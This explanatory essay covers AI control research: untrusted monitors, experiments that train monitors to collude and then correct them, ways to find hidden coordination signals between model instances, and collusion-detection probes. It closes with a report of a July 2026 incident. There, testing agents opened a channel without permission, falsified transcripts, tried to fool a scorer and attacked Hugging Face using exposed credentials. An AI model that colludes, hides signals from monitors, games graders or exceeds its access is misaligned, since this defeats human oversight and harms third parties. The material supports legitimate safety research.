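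The main danger of this design is that the monitor reads the policy model's cache before answering, and if the policy model was planning an attack, the cache contains that planning. Greenblatt worries that this could let the hostile intentions survive training that would have removed them from the policy model itself. A probe may be less exposed because a model might find it harder to control activations in its middle layers than to control its answers. Sharing the cache is the extreme opposite of other defences against collusion, which hide or reword parts of what the monitor sees.

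If the training does make the monitor honest, the developer could use it to improve the policy model as well as to raise alarms. Greenblatt suggests also training it to criticise the policy model's work and propose better actions. Its honesty might then extend to problems that humans can't check, such as sandbagging, and the developer could use its advice without training the policy model on the escape attempts.

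### The nearest tests

Nobody appears to have tested the whole design, though several experiments have tested parts of it or something similar.

Khullar and colleagues' follow-up questions are close to an untrained version of Greenblatt's monitor. The researchers warn that developers who choose this format to save money by sharing the cache will probably get a worse monitor. Greenblatt's design can't use their remedy of starting a fresh conversation, because that would need a new cache. Training on the policy model's own offences might overcome the bias, but they didn't test that.

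Anthropic has tested a similar design for catching misuse. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large model to recognise requests for dangerous biological information, and reused the model's existing computation for the other layers. This did slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25% to the cost of running the model. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The result shows that a little extra training can turn computation the model has already done into a good classifier. But the adversaries were the people writing the requests, and the model had no reason to hide what it knew. Cunningham and colleagues also didn't test the new classifier against attackers who were targeting it.

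The most encouraging evidence on add-on weights comes from Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B to each have a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one set of LoRA weights that made any of these copies describe its own habit when asked.

The same add-on weights worked on models with very different behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues tried them on 56 models that other researchers had given concerning behaviours and trained not to confess. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time when it could use the add-on weights, and 53% of the time with the next-best tool. Another model had been trained by researchers to exploit its grader's biases. It reported 16 of its 52 hidden behaviours with the weights and 2 without them, but it never reported the goal that connected these behaviours,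 which was to please the grader.

Greenblatt's monitor would face a harder version of this task. The model described its hidden behaviour in only 8–10% of answers when the behaviour was there before Shenoy and colleagues made their copies, compared with 22–26% when they added it afterwards. A caught model's motives would already be there before it was copied. The add-on weights describe general habits, while a monitor has to judge whether a particular action was bad. The weights can also produce false confessions. Models that didn't sandbag claimed to in about 16% of answers, compared with 33% for two models that did.

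### Training monitors to collude

*Model Organisms of Collusion* tests whether correcting one kind of collusion reduces others. Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues used ordinary untrusted monitors that read the policy model's work as text, so they did not test the shared cache.

The researchers had no model that colluded on its own, so they trained some to do so. They started with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and trained each on about 310 million tokens, roughly 80% of them from invented documents. These included logs, memos and exam transcripts that showed a fictional assistant, ATLAS-9, misbehaving in five ways and covering for each. They then trained the models on conversations in which the models played ATLAS-9, sometimes doing the work and sometimes reviewing it. They ran this second stage three times for each model, with different random starting conditions, which produced six colluding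 models.

Each kind of collusion was selective:

| Misbehaviour | What the monitor learned to approve | What it still had to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to anatomy questions | Wrong answers credited to itself or an unnamed AI | Wrong answers credited to a human |
| Backdoors in Python code | Python code with a backdoor | C++ or Java code with a backdoor |
| Reward hacking against a grading rubric | Reward hacking when no human would read the review | Reward hacking when a human was overseeing the work |
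| Sabotage of AI safety research through bad advice | Bad advice on safety research | Bad advice on other research |
| Measuring distances in furlongs | Answers in furlongs | Answers in other unusual units |

The furlongs are harmless. Their purpose was to show whether a correction would reach behaviour that had nothing to do with safety.

The training worked well enough for the experiment. The monitors approved 91–92% of the misbehaviour other than reward hacking, while the original Llama and Qwen models missed 18% and 25%. In one transcript, the monitor recognised sabotage, decided to cover for it because it concerned safety research, and planned wording that wouldn't give it away. This is clearly collusion, though a real schemer would probably not write down its plan so openly.

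### Four ways to correct a monitor

Rivera and colleagues then imagined that a developer had caught the monitor covering for reward hacking and knew nothing about the other four kinds of collusion. They had GPT-4.1-mini write two reviews of each of 300 reward-hacking submissions, one honest and one collusive. They also had honest reviews of 633 innocent submissions. They compared four ways of using this material:

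- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the monitor to imitate the 300 honest reviews.
- *Direct preference optimisation* gives the monitor both reviews of each submission and trains it to make the honest one more likely relative to the collusive one.
- *Negative preference optimisation* makes the collusive reviews less likely. At the same time, the monitor practises honest reviews of innocent work so that it doesn't forget how to write a review.
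- *Contrastive weight steering* trains one copy of the monitor on the honest reviews and another on the collusive ones. It then subtracts the second copy's weight changes from the first's and adds the result to the original monitor.

The subtraction in the last method works much like a contrast pair. If one weight rises by 0.3 in the honest copy and by 0.1 in the collusive copy, the monitor's weight rises by 0.2. The subtraction cancels the change the two copies share, which may come from both learning to write reviews.

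In each case, the monitor went through its training examples about three times. For comparison, Rivera and colleagues gave other copies the same amount of training on 300 unrelated conversations, and trained another set on only the honest reviews of innocent work. They measured the other four kinds of collusion in nine prompt formats that had never appeared in training, and the caught behaviour in the three formats that the corrective reviews had used. The average results were:

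| Training | Caught behaviour flagged afterwards | Other collusion left, Llama | Other collusion left, Qwen | Average reduction in other collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0–1% | 91% | 92% | n/a |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 98% | 19% | 18% | 81% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98% | 27% | 46% | 58% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 88% | 16% | 20% | 81% |
| Contrastive weight steering | 99% | 17% | 14% | 83% |
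| Honest reviews of innocent work only | 94% | 27% | 15% | 78% |
| Unrelated conversations | 64% (Llama), 0% (Qwen) | 56% | 93% | 38% (Llama), none (Qwen) |

Three of the four methods reduced the collusion that the developer hadn't caught from about 91% to between 14% and 20%. That is a large effect for 300 examples of a single behaviour, and it appeared in models from two developers. But on Llama, some of the improvement may come from further training of any kind, since even training on unrelated conversations removed more than a third of the collusion.

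A developer could not have predicted these results from how well each method repaired the caught behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation both repaired it almost perfectly, but supervised fine-tuning removed 81% of the other collusion and direct preference optimisation only 58%. Negative preference optimisation did less well on the caught behaviour, with one model flagging only 67% of it, but removed as much of the other collusion as supervised fine-tuning.

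The remaining 14–20% is no higher than the share that the original models missed through ordinary mistakes. But the failures were concentrated in particular kinds of misbehaviour, so the overall figure doesn't show that the collusion had gone. After contrastive weight steering, the Llama monitors still approved 44% of the answers in furlongs, which the original Llama had never missed. After supervised fine-tuning, the Qwen monitors still knowingly approved 42% of the sabotage, compared with 12% for the original. After direct preference optimisation, Qwen still approved 73% of the wrong medical answers. No method was best for every kind of misbehaviour, so a developer would not know in advance which kind of collusion its correction would miss.

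### Were the caught examples necessary?

The most surprising result came from monitors corrected using only honest reviews of innocent work. Although this training included no examples of misbehaviour, the monitors then flagged 94% of the reward hacking, and their other collusion fell by 78%.

Negative preference optimisation is a closer comparison, because it uses the same honest reviews and also trains against collusive reviews of the caught behaviour. Adding the training against collusive reviews raised the average reduction in other collusion only from 78% to 81%, and the share of reward hacking that the monitors flagged fell from 94% to 88%. With six models and so much variation between them, these differences are too small to show that the caught examples helped.

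Training on general honesty, without any reviews, could also work. Rivera and colleagues used 300 scenarios in which an assistant was under pressure to misstate a fact. Direct preference optimisation on these scenarios removed 83% of the other collusion, more than it did with reviews of the caught behaviour. But contrastive weight steering removed only 37%, and the share of control cases that the monitors judged correctly fell from 93% to 82% with direct preference optimisation.

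It isn't clear why reviews of innocent work helped so much, since the colluding monitors already judged most innocent work correctly. Practice at straightforward reviewing may have weakened a general habit of looking for reasons to cover. The reviews may also have changed how the monitors wrote. The collusive reviews of the caught behaviour all followed the step-by-step template that the monitors had learned while being taught to collude, but only 13 of the 300 honest ones did. That template included a step for deciding whether to cover, and a monitor that learned to skip it might have stopped colluding without becoming any more honest. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the training methods and datasets also differed in other ways.

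If the result holds for models that collude without being taught to, a developer could correct its monitor by training it on innocent work, before catching any misbehaviour. Innocent work is plentiful, and people can review it without first investigating an attack. Caught attempts might then be more useful for checking whether the correction had worked. But if a scheming monitor already reviews innocent work honestly, this training would have no dishonesty to correct, so the method might fail in the case that worries Greenblatt.

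### What the correction cost

A monitor could also appear to stop colluding by flagging everything. Rivera and colleagues checked for this with control cases, which were either innocent or showed misbehaviour that the monitor had never learned to cover for. After each of the four corrections, average accuracy on these cases stayed within two percentage points of the uncorrected monitors on Llama and within five on Qwen. Scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed, but mathematics scores were less stable. On a set of school-level problems, one of the three Llama monitors fell from 94% to 69% after contrastive weight steering and to 75% after direct preference optimisation, while the other two changed by no more than five points.

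A more detailed test found a problem that these averages had hidden. The researchers showed monitors the same wrong medical answer twice, credited once to the monitor or an unnamed AI and once to a person or a competing model. A colluding monitor would approve the first version and flag the second. After supervised fine-tuning or training on innocent work, the Llama monitors treated the two more equally, but partly because their detection rate for mistakes credited to others fell from 96% to about 60%.

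Contrastive weight steering did better. It raised detection of the monitors' own wrong answers to 89% on Llama and 72% on Qwen, and the monitors still caught at least 91% of others' wrong answers. However, it produced false alarms on up to 10% of pairs of correct answers, while training on innocent work produced none. These figures come from only 28 questions per test, but they weaken the case for relying on innocent work alone. They also show why a developer should measure how much a corrected monitor catches, as well as how equally it treats its copy's work and others' work.

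### A shared origin

The five kinds of collusion may have been easier to correct together because they had so much in common. Rivera and colleagues tried to keep them apart by training on each in a separate phase and using models from three developers to write the documents. But every document described the same assistant, ATLAS-9, and every phase changed the same weights. Later phases of the conversation training also repeated some material from earlier ones, and the collusive reviews had a similar structure. A correction could have reduced all five at once by teaching the monitor that ATLAS-9 no longer covers for misbehaviour.

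This doesn't necessarily make the experiment unrealistic. A real schemer's collusion might also have a single source, such as a wish to protect its copies, and training that weakened this source could have equally broad effects. But such a model would have a reason to resist the training. It could start reporting the offence the developer had caught and keep covering for the rest. The monitors in the experiment had only learned rules about when to cover, and had nothing to gain by hiding them.

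The experiment also leaves out the difficulty Greenblatt's design is meant to address. Other AI models wrote all the submissions the monitors reviewed. The monitors colluded because of a submission's content or the name attached to it, and had never learned to cover only for work they recognised as their twin's. Training on GPT-4.1-mini's reviews could therefore correct them even though the training data included none of their own work. A monitor that could recognise its twin's work might have learned to be honest only about other models' work.

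### Removed or only suppressed?

Rivera and colleagues measured only the monitors' behaviour, so they can't say whether the correction removed the tendency to collude or just covered it with a stronger habit of flagging. They cite earlier research in which safety training hid a backdoor planted in a model but didn't remove it. In other work, training on harmless material hid misalignment that returned in situations resembling the model's original training.

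Their sabotage results show how a measure of collusion can mislead. The original models approved 71–79% of the sabotaged advice, mostly because they didn't notice anything wrong. The researchers therefore counted an approval as collusion only if the monitor's reasoning showed that it had recognised the sabotage. By that measure, negative preference optimisation reduced collusion to 1% on Llama and 6% on Qwen, but both corrected monitors still approved 14% of the sabotaged advice. In the approvals not counted as collusion, the monitors may have missed the sabotage, or they may have noticed it and stopped saying so.

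The other corrected monitors approved at most 7% of the sabotage, except the Qwen monitors after supervised fine-tuning, which approved 43%. Most were therefore much better at catching sabotage than the original models. Learning to cover for sabotage had apparently also taught them to recognise it, and after the correction they used that knowledge to catch it. The knowledge would be just as useful to a monitor that went back to colluding. The researchers tested for a relapse only by changing the prompt format, not by recreating the situations in which the monitors had first learned to collude.

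## How can caught transcripts be searched for coordination signals?

Training had already taught Rivera and colleagues' monitors when to cover for another instance, so they needed no message from it. Instances attempting something more complicated may have to find each other first. In Redwood Research's 2024 essay, Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect a serious escape attempt to involve several instances with different information, so a scheming model may need a signal that reliably enlists its copies. The signal might also have to work on models with somewhat different training, since a developer could otherwise defeat it by using a mixture of models. A developer that finds the signal in one caught attempt can search for it everywhere else.

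In *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) tested the skills agents would need to pass information to each other without their overseers noticing. Most models at the time had little of this ability, though GPT-4 had noticeably more. Motwani and colleagues also pointed out that secret collusion doesn't require a wish to deceive. Suppose two agents assess a job applicant and a human checks that they never mention the applicant's gender. If using gender would improve the agents' scores, training could push them to pass it on in a form the human doesn't notice.

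### Four ways to coordinate

*Open messages* are the easiest coordination signals to investigate. Instances leave them where several instances can read them, such as in a shared file or on the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026. Anyone who finds the place can read the messages, so the developer mainly has to work out where instances could have left them.

A *hidden message* looks like ordinary output but carries extra information for a reader who knows the scheme. In theory, the sender can make such text statistically identical to innocent text, so no monitor that reads only the text can detect it. But the sender and receiver must use the same scheme. Unless each can work it out alone, they have to communicate to agree on it, and the developer may find that communication more easily than the hidden messages.

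Instances might also recognise a cue that they never agreed on. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, had one instance of a model describe two words, one of which was secretly the target. A separate instance then had to identify the target from the descriptions. A word pair counted as a success only if the second instance was right with each word as the target in turn, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the sender could signal openly, five of the seven models succeeded more than 90% of the time. They then told the sender to hide the signal from outside readers, and counted a trial as a failure if a small inspecting model noticed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 92% of pairs, while the other six models succeeded on 5% to 64%. Both instances knew they were playing a signalling game, so this measures what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they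 would try on their own.

Finally, instances may have *shared dispositions* that lead them to act alike without any signal. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models games in which players benefit from choosing the same option but cannot communicate. The models often matched or outperformed people, and models from the same family coordinated best because their answers varied less. In such cases there is no message to find, and a search could at most turn up some feature of the situation that all the instances responded to. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that this kind of coordination is more reliable when agents share files or other artefacts, interact repeatedly and have common knowledge. The developer can check its records for shared artefacts and repeated interaction.

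### Searching the record

The developer starts by tracing what each instance read and when. For each instance that joined the attempt, the developer collects everything it read before its behaviour changed, since anything it read afterwards can't have recruited it. The trace should include indirect routes, such as a file that one instance copied from another, or an action that an instance observed.

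Next, the developer compares the inputs that preceded cooperation with similar inputs that didn't. If all the cooperating instances were working on network security and the others were writing marketing copy, almost every technical word would look like a signal. The most useful comparison is with instances that received the same message and ignored, refused or reported it.

The developer can then list the features that are unusually common before cooperation, such as words, formatting, file names, or patterns in the model's activations. These features can still be weak evidence of coordination when real attempts are rare. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of the messages that led to cooperation and 0.2% of ordinary messages, a 300-fold difference. If one message in 10,000 is a real attempt to coordinate, a million messages include 100 real attempts. The phrase appears in 60 of those and in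 about 2,000 ordinary messages, so only about 3% of the messages containing it are real attempts.

Testing a long list of candidates also produces false finds. If the developer tests 20,000 features and keeps every one with less than a 1 in 1,000 probability of looking so unusual by chance, it should expect about 20 finds even when there is no signal. A much stricter threshold would reduce false finds, and a rare phrase might still pass it. The chance that a phrase found in 0.2% of ordinary messages would appear in at least three of five unrelated messages is less than one in 10 million. But for a feature found in 10% of ordinary messages, the chance is nearly 1%, so 20,000 such features would produce well over a hundred false finds. The search therefore works worst on signals made of common features, which a model trying to avoid notice would presumably use. Adding variants of one attempt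 doesn't help, because they share most of their wording.

More data would reduce these accidents, but a phrase might still be common before cooperation because it names the program that the instances were attacking. It would then appear in nearly every relevant message even if nobody used it as a signal.

The last step is to remove or reword the suspected feature, leave everything else unchanged, and run the receiving model again many times. If cooperation becomes much rarer, the feature was helping to cause it. Comparing existing records can't establish this, because their inputs differ in many ways at once. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, include the same test in their ideal definition of collusion, which requires that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without the communication. They use a weaker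 definition in practice because a monitor often can't rerun the agents, but a developer that has preserved the caught model can.

Comparing the model's responses to the original message and to a version with the suspected feature edited may take many reruns. A fall in cooperation from 80% to 20% would be obvious after 25 reruns of each version, but reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400. The developer should also make an edit of similar size to an unsuspected part of the message, in case any edit reduces cooperation. It should then try adding the feature to an innocent message, to see whether the feature alone is enough to produce cooperation.

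### Testing suspected signals

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used this method in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule against cheating. In the team experiments, they could first read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

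The agents may have copied the cheat because they took the word "accepted" to mean that cheating was allowed, or because the code showed them how to do it. To separate these explanations, Vaid kept the code the same but added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents copied the cheat even without its approval. Deleting the whole entry would not have separated the explanations, because it would have removed both the permission and the method.

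Vaid also tested a chat message in which the cheater endorsed the cheat, which looks much more like a recruitment signal. The message had no effect: 53 of 84 agents cheated with it, and 54 cheated without it. If cheaters had tended to post such messages in the records a developer was comparing, the developer would probably have put the messages near the top of its list of possible signals.

In their reasoning, the agents often cited the acceptance as a reason to copy the code. Vaid considers the label experiments better evidence, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour. The agents were following an example, and nobody was secretly recruiting them, so the study demonstrates the method only on open messages.

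When a message is hidden, the developer may not know which words to change. It could reword the whole message or change how the receiver interprets it. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, tried changing the interpretation in a blackjack game where one player secretly told another whether the remaining cards were favourable. They used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words it is disposed to say, and swapped the concepts "hot" and "negative" inside the receiver. The receiver then read 57% of the unfavourable hands as favourable, up from 2%. Swapping random pairs of concepts had no such effect, which is strong evidence that the receiver was using "hot" and "negative" to decode the message. But Molinari and Bettineschi knew what the message was about, and a developer investigating a real attempt might not.

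A pattern in a model's activations can also contribute to collusion without being enough to start it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports that erasing one such pattern from colluding agents reduced the share of runs in which collusion succeeded from 41% to 26%. When a random pattern was erased instead, the share was 43%. But adding the original pattern to agents that had refused to collude did not make them join in.

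### Detecting collusion between agents

A developer can run this search only after catching misbehaviour, so several groups have tried to detect collusion directly from agents' text, actions or activations.

*Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that read text, using a simulated engineering team's chat that included two scheming AI agents. Neither schemer knew whether there was another, and they succeeded if each correctly named the other within 15 rounds. With no advice on how to signal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's schemers succeeded in 70% of three-agent chats and 37% of seven-agent chats, compared with 25% and 3% expected from random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded without advice.

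Across nine combinations of monitor and model, the monitors caught only 17–45% of Gemini's successful pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary agents. Reading the whole conversation afterwards did not solve the problem. A simpler game suggests one reason. A monitor saw vague messages between a schemer and a known accomplice and decided how heavily to punish them. In their reasoning, the monitors identified these messages as attempts to collude 81–99% of the time, but they often punished them lightly because the sender could plausibly deny the attempt. When Kaushik and colleagues removed the messages, the accomplice cooperated substantially less.

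In one test, probes on model activations detected collusion much better than models reading the transcripts. Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench, in which four agents discuss a decision and two of them may have secret instructions to steer it. They trained probes on these discussions and tested them on a blackjack game with hidden messages. On each of four models, the best method distinguished colluding groups from honest ones with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude models reading the transcripts couldn't tell the two apart without examples, and Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs when given some. But on a more varied set of tasks, including sabotaged code review and slanted news coverage, the best probe method caught 38% of collusion at a 1% false positive rate.

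Mohsin and Rahman found a flaw in this kind of test. Only the colluding agents had received an instruction to collude, so a probe could do well by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell the refusers from the colluders (its AUC was 0.46).

They then trained a new probe with refusers among its innocent examples. Its AUC on colluders and refusers was 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model had read. Two other probes learned from agents that had received identical instructions and made their own choice about whether to join. One compared only the agents that joined with those that refused, while the other also learned from innocent agents with no instruction to collude. The table shows how many of 1,000 collusion attempts each method caught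 before the agents voted, at a 1% false positive rate:

| Method | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| NARCBench probe method | 6% |
| Probe trained only on agents' own choices | 19% |
| Word-counting classifier | 20% |
| Best language model reading the conversation | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices and extra innocent examples | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as innocent examples | 86% |

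The 86% figure is the least informative for a developer, because a model that schemes on its own account has no instruction to detect. The 45% figure is closer to what the developer needs. Mohsin and Rahman gave similar probes more examples of agents that had joined, but this made little difference. Text monitors were limited because in 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's secret goal before the vote. A rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option detected nothing before the vote and had an AUC of 0.99 after it, by which time it was too late.

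Mohsin and Rahman also trained some agents to have the goal of colluding, without instructing them to collude. The probe from the table's last row still ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly, but at the threshold set earlier it also flagged 21–28% of innocent runs. A probe trained on agents' choices flagged no innocent runs, but caught only 14% of the colluding ones. These results suggest that probes can detect a collusive goal even when agents haven't been instructed to collude, though the developer would have to recalibrate the probes. However, the probes might have picked up some other trace of the training.

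Detecting collusion that nobody planted is harder still. Rose and colleagues had pairs of agents review each other's work when a technical fault kept them from seeing enough of it to judge. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent improperly accepted the other's work. The best of the five probe methods had an AUC of 0.73, and three were no better than chance. Only two of the 229 cases contained any open statement of collusion, and some may have been poor judgement rather than collusion. In other episodes from the same kind of environment, Mohsin and Rahman's probe performed at chance, while word counts reached an AUC of 0.89 because the agents discussed their arrangement openly. A developer would therefore want to check both text and activations.

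All these probes need labelled examples of collusion. Molinari and Bettineschi designed a method that doesn't. It looks for concepts that appear in two agents' activations but not in the rest of the group's. On the NARCBench committees its average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.99 for trained probes. However, it assumes that honest agents all have similar jobs. When agents had different roles, such as a programmer and three reviewers, honest pairs also shared concepts that the others lacked, and the AUC fell to 0.52. Investigators could still use the method to choose which pairs of instances to examine first.

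None of these activation methods works when agents belong to different companies that won't share their models' internals. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) proposes a way to detect collusion without access to those internals and describes when any such method must fail.

### Using a confirmed signal

The most direct use is a monitoring rule. A rule that is right 3% of the time would give reviewers too many false alarms on its own, but the developer can combine it with other evidence. Suppose the receiving instance does something unusual after 80% of the real messages and 1% of the ordinary ones that contain the phrase. Requiring both signs would leave 48 real cases and about 20 false alarms per million messages, so about 70% of the alarms would be right. The drawback is that the alarm comes after the second instance has started to act.

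Describing the signal can also help a monitor that reads text. When Kaushik and colleagues told their monitors what strategies the schemers had used, the share of Gemini's successful pairs that the monitors caught rose from 17–45% to 27–54%. Even with this information, the best monitor still missed about half the pairs.

The developer can also show the signal to other models. If it has changed its training methods to try to produce a model that doesn't scheme, Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest checking whether the new model cooperates with the old one's attempts to coordinate. Cooperation would be a clear warning, but a lack of it is harder to interpret. The new model may be trustworthy, or it may not have understood the signal, since Shirnin and Kudelya found that models coordinate less well with models from other families than with their own.

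This test is informative only if the new model has not learned about the signal in training. If its training data describes the caught attempt, the model may recognise the test and behave well. It might also learn a signal it would otherwise never have used. The developer must therefore filter transcripts and reports of the attempt out of later training data, which becomes difficult once those reports are public.

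Greenblatt and Shlegeris also suggest using the signal on a model that sandbags. Such a model might try its hardest during an escape attempt, so the developer could send the signal to make it believe that one was under way, then train a copy to work equally hard without the signal. They warn that this might turn an inconsistent schemer into a more consistent one, and they would use the method only on tasks where people can check the results and the main worry is poor performance.

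### If the models change the signal

One objection is that models will drop a signal once they know people have found it. Models can adapt when they get feedback. In a 50-round version of Kaushik and colleagues' game, the schemer saw how heavily the monitor had punished each message. Claude and Gemini gradually became less direct and earned more, while GPT-5.1 gained little. Mohsin and Rahman's detector caught 87% of attempts when agents hadn't been told about the monitoring, 71% when they had, and 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it. In the last case, resetting the detector's threshold recovered much of the loss.

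Information about what happened to one copy of a deployed model doesn't automatically reach the others. It would have to reach them through a shared file, later training, or something they read online, and the developer has some control over the first two. Quietly logging a signal reveals less than visibly blocking every message that contains it.

The instances would also have to settle on the same replacement. That would be easy if they could discuss it, but the developer might find the discussion. Otherwise, they would each have to recognise the same cue independently. Most of the models Shirnin and Kudelya tested were unreliable at this when they had to hide what they were doing, which suggests that losing a signal would be a setback for them. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded more than 90% of the time, so this protection may not last as models become more capable.

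## What did the agents' message board of July 2026 reveal about coordination?

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI shut down an internal server that its AI agents had been using, without permission, to leave each other messages. It brought a rebuilt server online the next day and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had found a different way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had asked these agents to work together, whereas in most experiments on collusion, researchers instruct or train agents to collude.

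### What the agents wanted

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

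Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper describing the test, and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it.

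On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to extract private data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join in. Of 533 agents already established on the board, over 90% took part. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI realised only a week later that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

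### How the investigators worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the board, which had about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

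OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled messages about the attack and found that most of the agents that wrote them were missing from the set. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI selected every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the board. From a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators then found the exact action that posted each of 93 messages and the likely author of nearly all the rest.

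They needed the larger set to learn that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts and to reconstruct the agents' biggest joint projects. A developer searching for coordination signals could easily make the same mistake by collecting only the transcripts that look like the attack, and would then miss agents that had merely answered a question or passed on a tool.

To sort the board, the investigators used text patterns, most of which AI agents had written for them. Apart from files, the messages from 7 to 13 July that they could classify were as follows:

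| Type of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as claiming a job or calling a halt | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript 12 times, each time looking for a different behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human. It rated each example it found from 1 to 5. Other agents running on the same model read the highest-rated examples and a random sample of the rest, then wrote summaries, which the investigators spot-checked. The whole analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

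### How the agents found and organised one another

The board started without a recruitment signal. All the agents installed software from the same server, and some noticed traces of other agents' activity there. One agent discovered that it could write to the server, and seven hours later concluded that its task was impossible. It realised that others might be stuck on similar tasks, and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent reasoned "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board.

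The board's founder didn't know that other agents had started a smaller one elsewhere on the server about five hours earlier. Agents had therefore come up with the same idea twice in one day, and a different group had done so in May. Copies of a model that face the same obstacle with the same tools may not need to agree on a channel in advance, so removing one channel may not stop them from creating another.

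Most agents named themselves after their tasks, often including the task's number, so agents with the same task could recognise each other and form teams. A typical message began with a label such as ASK, ANSWER or URGENT, named its recipient and sender, and ended with a place to reply. The investigators counted 24,778 messages addressed to particular agents, and suspect the true number was much higher. The names confused the investigators, who at first took "PHASEONE" for a project stage and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

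The agents also began their messages with "zz" to put them at the top of the list, because the tool they used to read the server sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order. Somebody looking for a secret signal could have mistaken the prefix for one. The investigators used it to pick out the 1.2 million relevant entries from about 20 million. When they examined the remainder with an OpenAI researcher, they found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

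New conventions spread unevenly. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever posted there. About five hours later, a second agent found the main message list too cluttered and had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. About eight hours after that, an agent looked at another agent's mailbox and reasoned that it would adopt the "new convention". The board alone would show only a series of mailboxes, so the investigators had to match messages with the reasoning of the agents that read them to tell copying from independent invention.

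On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents responded by adding digital signatures to important messages, and by the end of the day 19 agents had signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Agents on the board also developed something like management. The board's founder passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to the successor. Agents also claimed ownership of shared resources and could post a HOLD or VETO to stop one another. These rules sometimes worked well, but one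 agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before taking silence as consent.

### Taking on one another's goals

Some of the agents' projects required a volunteer to risk its own task, for instance by submitting its work early so that the others could learn about the scoring. Recruiters, who could be insistent, looked for agents with little budget left. When one agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours, another told it to honour its commitment because the result would save "hundreds" of others. The reluctant agent reasoned that it didn't want to throw away its remaining budget but that fairness required it, and it appears to have gone ahead.

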